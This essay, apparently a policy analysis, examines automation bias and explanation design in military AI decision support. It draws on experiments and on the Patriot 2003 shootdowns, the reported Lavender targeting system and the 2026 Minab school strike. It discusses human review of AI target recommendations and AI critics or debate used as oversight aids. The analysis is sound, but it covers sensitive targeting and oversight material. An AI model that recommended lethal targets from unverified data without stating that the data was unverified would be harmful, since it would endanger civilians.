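A 2024 fact-checking experiment by Chenglei Si and colleagues suggests a more modest benefit. ChatGPT's explanations made people less accurate when the model was wrong. Over-reliance fell when the model generated arguments both for and against a claim, but people who read both arguments did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

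A small military simulation also supports showing evidence rather than a decision. In 2007 Ericka Rovira and colleagues had 18 people match friendly units to enemy targets, using software that either recommended decisions or only organised the information. When a fairly reliable system made a mistake, recommendations reduced accuracy more than organised information did. When the system was less reliable, both kinds did harm, so leaving out the recommendation does not protect people from bad data.

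Miller accepts that evaluating evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. Miller intends the method for fairly important decisions that people make infrequently and have time to explore. That could include approving one plan for the evening, but not sorting through 300 options. Miller also admits that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

Hiding the recommendation may not always be necessary. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on an early diagnosis did badly, but those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A display could support this by putting the strongest evidence against Plan A directly beneath the recommendation.

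### Aircraft identification and West Point cadets

Few of these experiments involve military decisions. *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making* (Lai, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reviews more than 80 papers and lists only one task on military planning.

In the largest experiment in a security setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. After each answer, most participants received advice from a supposed AI program or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

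People with middling knowledge and experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice, at a predicted rate of 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI are overconfident about what it can do. These rates include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they do not directly measure over-reliance. The experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not test training, but a short introductory course on AI could conceivably make officers more likely to defer to it.

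Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians of similar age from the earlier experiment. The cadets changed their answers after 14% of the advice and the civilians after 23%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets relied on the advice more appropriately, and think military education may be part of the reason.

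The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds without advice, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians. With only two possible answers, 52% is close to guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. The researchers surveyed the civilians in 2022 but the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that it was still in testing. Civilians changed theirs almost equally often in both cases. Paying attention to testing is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

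None of this tests explanations, because the advice came without reasons. Cadets also differ from serving officers, who seldom take part in such experiments. The Navy's 1996 display test is an exception.

### Deciding in seconds

Time pressure makes advice harder to check, so it should increase over-reliance. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gives only weak evidence of this, because its harder rounds changed both the time limit (seven or ten seconds) and how much of the aircraft people could see. In those rounds, people changed their answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often. When an important feature was completely hidden, they could not verify the advice, so following it may have been reasonable.

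In 2024 Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues tested time pressure more directly, using logic puzzles. They found that time pressure changed which kinds of AI help were most useful, and that people who tended to over-rely on AI used the help differently from those who did not. A display that works well in an unhurried trial may therefore need another test at operational speed, with a range of users.

Time pressure also limits what a person can do with an explanation. *The Decision to Verify* cites an experiment on medical questions in which people with access to AI checked facts much less and performed worse. An officer with two minutes will probably check even less. The most useful explanation may then be a single claim that could overturn the plan, with the evidence already open beside it.

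A rule set in advance, such as a limit on the age of images, can replace some of this checking. Even a tired officer can apply it immediately, no matter how persuasive the explanation is.

### A second system that criticises the plan

A headquarters could also have another AI system look for faults. This might save the officer time, but the officer would still have to decide when to believe the machine. In 2024 Zhuoran Lu and colleagues reported three experiments on second opinions. When people always saw a second opinion next to the AI's recommendation, they over-relied on the AI less but under-relied on it more. It made no difference whether the opinion came from another person or another AI model. When people could choose whether to ask another person for an opinion, over-reliance sometimes fell without an increase in under-reliance.

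Arguing against the recommendation has given more promising results. In 2024, Chun-Wei Chiang and colleagues had a language model play devil's advocate in group discussions. They found some evidence that groups relied on the AI's recommendations more appropriately when the devil's advocate argued against those recommendations, and groups usually reported little or no extra workload. The experiment resembles a headquarters more closely than most do, because several people discuss the decision together.

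The danger is greater when the critic finds nothing wrong. Mishra and colleagues showed some participants separate verdicts on each car, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications. Seeing verdicts that agreed made people follow more of the right advice (80% instead of 71%) but reject less of the wrong advice (25% instead of 37.5%). Seeing verdicts that disagreed had almost no effect.

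The agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because both verdicts came from the same model and the researchers had arranged for the advice to be right 75% of the time in both situations. If two independent systems are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no question, they are right 90% of the time when they agree. If the second system repeats the first one's mistakes, the figure stays at 75%. A critic that uses the same model as the planner and reads the same 30-hour-old image of the road will probably miss the same problem. A critic with a different model and, where possible, different data would be more useful.

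A critic can also raise too many objections. Suppose 10 of 100 plans are unsound, and the critic objects to eight of those and to 27 of the 90 sound plans. The officer then has 35 objections, of which 27 are mistaken. If the officer can settle each one in two minutes, catching the eight bad plans takes 70 minutes. If the objections are vague warnings that the enemy may do something else, the officer has no good way to tell which eight to believe.

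In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a format that made arguments easier to check. Two language models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the human judge could not read in full. Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% with no help. Software marked which of the models' quotations appeared in the story, so the judges could quickly verify part of each argument. A critic of Plan A could likewise attach the order showing that the supporting artillery battery has to leave at 16:00, an hour before the blocking force is in position.

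## What is lost when explanation is thin: Patriot, Lavender and Minab

A *thin explanation* is a recommendation shown with a score or label but without its reasons, alternatives or data gaps. Experiments can measure how many bad recommendations people accept when they are shown so little, but an armed force can lose more than accuracy. Errors go unnoticed because nothing on the screen looks wrong. Officers cannot apply knowledge that the software lacks, and they have no grounds for refusing a plan that makes them uneasy. Afterwards, investigators may not be able to find out which input was wrong, so the force learns nothing from the error. It also becomes unclear whether the officer, the people who kept the data or the people who built the software should be held responsible.

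Three real cases show some of these losses. They all concern attacks rather than plans like blocking a bridge, and the evidence for them varies widely. Official inquiries have reported on the American Patriot missiles that destroyed two friendly aircraft in 2003. Most public information about Lavender, an Israeli system, comes from unnamed officers whom the Israeli military contradicts. Many details of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, come from leaks, because the Pentagon has not published its investigation.

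### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is an air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies each one and shows its crew which to engage. It can also fire automatically. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to its base, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. On April 2, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18 Hornet.

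In 2004, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path met the criteria. Those criteria were very broad, covering missiles available anywhere in the world rather than only those Iraq might have. The Patriot crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was also waiting for some of its communications equipment, so the crew had limited information about other aircraft nearby.

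The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire at an object that seemed to be heading for them. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

A fuller display might have read, "Anti-radiation missile: matches on speed and descent. An aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem would also match." This would have let the crew use what they knew about the airfield and given them a reason to wait a few more seconds. They might still have fired, because a crew that expects to die within a minute has a strong reason to fire first. Narrower classification criteria could have prevented the alarm without the crew having to do anything.

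According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the Patriot crew that shot down the Hornet saw a ballistic missile track on its screen, but there was no missile. Interference between two Patriot radars had probably created the track. The system needed human approval to fire at anti-radiation missiles but was set to fire at ballistic missiles automatically. When the commander ordered the launchers from standby to ready, two missiles launched immediately. They found no ballistic missile and locked on to White's Hornet.

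Giving reasons for the classification would probably not have helped here, because nothing available to the software indicated that the track was false. A plain statement of what "ready" would do might have helped, because the order in effect authorised firing, whether or not the commander meant it to.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles. Suppose the software mistook one sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never missed a real one. It would raise about four false alarms and nine true ones, so nearly a third would be false. A crew that sees only the word "missile" cannot know how often the alarms are wrong. The board judged that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft, and recommended giving operators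 more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army's research laboratory who had worked on the Patriot for many years, worried more about the crews than about their screens. In *Patriot Wars* (2017) and earlier reports, he criticised the Army for automating the system without working out what people would then do, and for training crews through routine drills. Tests had shown long before the war that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. The Army neither solved the problem nor taught crews when to expect it. Hawley also doubts that people can watch a mostly reliable machine for long periods and then intervene well at short notice.

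On Hawley's account, the failure to learn came more before the two losses than after them. The people who ran the tests knew something the crews needed to know, but the crews were neither shown it on their screens nor taught it in training. The inquiries afterwards established much of what had gone wrong. The British inquiry listed causes in the software's criteria, the rules for firing, the crew's training, the battery's isolation and the Tornado's own equipment. Spreading responsibility so widely may be fair, but it also means that no single person or office was clearly responsible for preventing the accident.

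### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli military had used software called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Abraham's sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender gave people scores from 1 to 100 and had at one stage marked as many as 37,000.

According to the officers, staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand early in the war and found Lavender about 90% accurate. They then received sweeping permission to use its lists, and nobody required them to examine why the software had chosen a name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and having "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

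If that error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. Checking each person's sex can catch only the women among them. If one in five of them were women, the check would remove 740 names and leave 2,960. The error rate may also be too low, because it depends on who counts as a militant. One officer said the data used to train Lavender had included civil defence workers. If so, the software could match its training data perfectly and still mark the wrong people.

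The Israeli military denies the central claims. It told the Guardian that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target to verify that it meets the requirements of international law. The Guardian also reported on a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence colonel described using machine learning to find unknown militants from data on known ones. The lecture makes the officers' description of the technology more believable, but it doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each name.

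Whether reasons would have helped depends on whose account is right. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked a person who was using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. If the screen had given the phone as the main reason for a score of 85, the analyst would have known to check who had it now. But nobody could find that out in 20 seconds, and officers under orders to get through the list would have had little use for the information. Explanation without more time would probably have saved few people. If the military's account is right, analysts already had the underlying intelligence and reviewed it properly, so the case is not an example of thin explanation.

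In both accounts, a person approved each target, so approval records alone cannot settle the dispute. An outside investigator would also need to know what each analyst saw, how long they looked at it and how often they rejected a target.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm in war, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack, and the intended target was a Revolutionary Guard base next to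 the school.

American records still listed the school building as part of the base, and two news investigations have traced how this happened. CNN reported on the final weeks before the strike. 袁 (2026) summarises CNN's findings for Xinhua, China's state news agency, in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*. The Los Angeles Times looked further back, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

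| Date | Reported event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | School and base share one compound | Satellite image |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance | Satellite image |
| 2019 | An analyst notes the changes in a digital tool with no link to the target database | Los Angeles Times report |
| December 2025 | People appear to be playing in the schoolyard | Satellite image |
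| Early 2026 | Two databases show that information on Iranian targets needs updating before use, but senior commanders go ahead | Three unnamed sources, to CNN |
| February 28, 2026 | Missiles hit the school | Video, missile fragments and casualty reports |

The physical changes and the strike are well established. Just Security reports that the fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that no other country in the war is known to operate. The accounts of the analyst's note and the bypassed warnings come from unnamed people, although two separate news organisations found evidence that information existed and did not affect the decision.

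The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on people entering changes by hand. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that other people reviewed the building several times after 2019, but nobody corrected its entry.

Time pressure made things worse. CNN's sources said Pentagon leaders kept pressing for more targets as the war approached. Analysts first updated the mobile targets that most directly threatened US forces, such as missile launchers and aircraft. They left many lower-priority entries unchanged, some with information a decade old. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The article adds that the warnings were part of the software staff use to develop targets.

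The system disclosed a data gap and people with authority reportedly chose to ignore it, so missing explanation was not the whole problem. But the explanation may still have been thin. According to Common Dreams, the messages told commanders that the target intelligence "needed to be re-vetted", and none of the reports suggests that the messages mentioned a fence or a school. If 600 of 1,000 targets carry the same warning and one of those 600 is a school, the warning raises the chance that a given target is the school from one in 1,000 to one in 600. A commander in a hurry could easily treat such a warning as a formality.

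A specific warning would have been much harder to dismiss. It could have read, "Listed as naval facility. Record predates 2016. 2019 analyst note: site has changed. December 2025 image: walled yard, people playing." Military experts told Semafor that a target identified as a school would have come off the list. Better information on the screen would probably have been more likely to change the outcome here than in the other two cases.

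However, an account of the software's reasoning would not have been enough. "Recommended because the database lists it as a Revolutionary Guard facility" would have described that reasoning faithfully and still have led to the strike. The officer needed the date of the record and the contents of the other tool, including the analyst's note, which the software could not show unless the two were connected. Even then, commanders might not have read the message. A firmer safeguard is to block any target with an out-of-date record until a named officer either updates the record or signs for an exception. This would also show afterwards who decided to go ahead.

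### Human error or reliance on AI

Less than three weeks after the strike, the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that people had caused the mistake. Former military officials and others familiar with the campaign said the base was a deliberate target, meaning one that planners choose in advance. It had probably been on a list Central Command built over decades, and AI mostly helped with unknown or moving targets. On this account, analysts had missed changes in the satellite images or failed to enter public information about the school.

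In September, Bloomberg attributed a larger role to AI. Officials familiar with the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg of a chain of failures that included outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026). Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

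The September account is probably the better guide to what the investigators concluded, since its sources knew the findings. But the two accounts are largely compatible. The record went out of date around 2016, before Project Maven began, and people then failed to correct it for years. Old target data was a familiar problem. The Decoder notes that some of the data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The software could have turned an old entry into a recommendation that looked current, and produced so many others that nobody examined it properly.

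Defense One (2026) argues that Maven moves targets along faster than people can validate them. This is plausible but hard to prove from one strike. Staffs without Maven might have bombed the same building from the same list, but they would have had time for fewer targets and might have left out a low-priority one.

Albergotti also thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have found the school. That depends on what data the AI uses. A program that searches public listings and compares old satellite images with new ones might well have caught the error, but one that ranks entries in the target database would have repeated it. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Anthropic's Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The most important detail here is whether any of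 these programs processed recent images of Minab before the strike, which is not publicly known.

In October the retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He is very likely right, but this leaves open how much the person knew. Someone can freely decide to strike a site while relying entirely on a database to identify it as a naval facility.

### What changed afterwards

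Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff now have more public information about civilian activity near targets and stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

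These changes address the right problem, since a cross-check against public sources might have found the school. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases. Someone has to do that separately, or the next headquarters to use the entry will get the same error. More flags will help only if commanders act on them, which they reportedly did not do in the Minab case.

The lessons have not spread far beyond Maven. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a later CNN report by Cohen, describes three stages of review that normally follow a notable strike. The first two took about a week and indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third, analysts go through all the relevant intelligence, but nobody had ordered it by early July. Central Command had also allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators learned from interviews,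 although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes.

A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and was taking time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. *Yes, the Minab school case investigation is “complex”* (2026) makes a *Lawfire*-style defence of a slow inquiry, and such defences have some force.

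(*Lawfire* is the Duke University law blog that published it.) But the investigators had submitted a first version in April, and Central Command still had it in July. The Associated Press (2026) reported that there was no final accounting more than 120 days after the strike, although the military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school. The inquiry was still unpublished in late October. By then a UN mission had reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

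So many layers were involved that the people responsible for one can blame another. The Defense Intelligence Agency runs the databases, Central Command chose and reviewed the targets, senior commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings, and Maven passed the entry along. Only a published account of who saw what, and when, could establish who was responsible.

### How long a review takes

The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. One person could review 1,000 recommendations in 5.6 hours at the 20 seconds per name that the Israeli officer described. At ten minutes each, the review would take 167 hours, which would require about 14 people working 12-hour shifts without breaks.

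Fourteen people are not many for a command fighting a war. At the campaign's average of about 340 strikes a day, five people could have given each target ten minutes. Planners also choose deliberate targets well in advance, so about three people could spend an hour on each of 1,000 targets over the 30 days before a war.

The main obstacle may be finding people who can do this work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the posts. Updating an old entry can also take much longer than ten minutes if someone has to obtain new images. Shanahan still saw no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence.

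Reviewers also get worse at spotting errors when errors are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools, a task like screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in 100 did. Someone who has approved 300 valid targets in a row may similarly fail to notice that the next one is a school.

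Both problems are reasons to concentrate reviews on the doubtful cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 targets have fresh records, of which 1% are wrong, and the other 100 have old records, of which 15% are wrong. The staff has time for 100 ten-minute reviews, and each review of a wrong record has an 80% chance of exposing the error. Reviewing 100 targets picked at random would find about two of the 24 errors, while reviewing the 100 old records would find about 12.

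Review priorities should also depend on the harm an error could cause. A wrong entry for a radar on an empty hilltop may waste a missile, while one for a building in a town may kill a classroom of children. Reviewers should therefore first check old records of places where civilians may be, even if the targets have little military importance. Before Minab, analysts reportedly did nearly the reverse, updating the most threatening targets first. This made sense for protecting US forces, and a strike on a missile launcher needs a recent position to hit it. But it left fixed, low-priority sites unchecked, and commanders struck some of them anyway.

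Commanders could have postponed strikes on the unverified sites. Leaving a site off the first day's list takes no review time, and the sites that analysts had ranked lowest were by definition the ones a commander could most easily do without. People and equipment may leave a base once a war has begun, so a commander has to weigh that risk against the risk that an entry is wrong. The commander can do this only if the screen shows which entries nobody has verified.

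Reviewers can also use a quick look at every target to decide which ones get a longer look. If they spend 20 seconds on each of 1,000 targets and then half an hour on each of the most doubtful 100, the total is about 56 hours, or five people on 12-hour shifts. The quick look has to include useful evidence, such as the date of the record, the oldest and newest images side by side, and any school or hospital on a public map. A reviewer who saw only "naval facility" might have learned nothing more in ten minutes, but one who saw the 2013 and 2025 images of Minab together might have noticed the wall and the schoolyard in 20 seconds.
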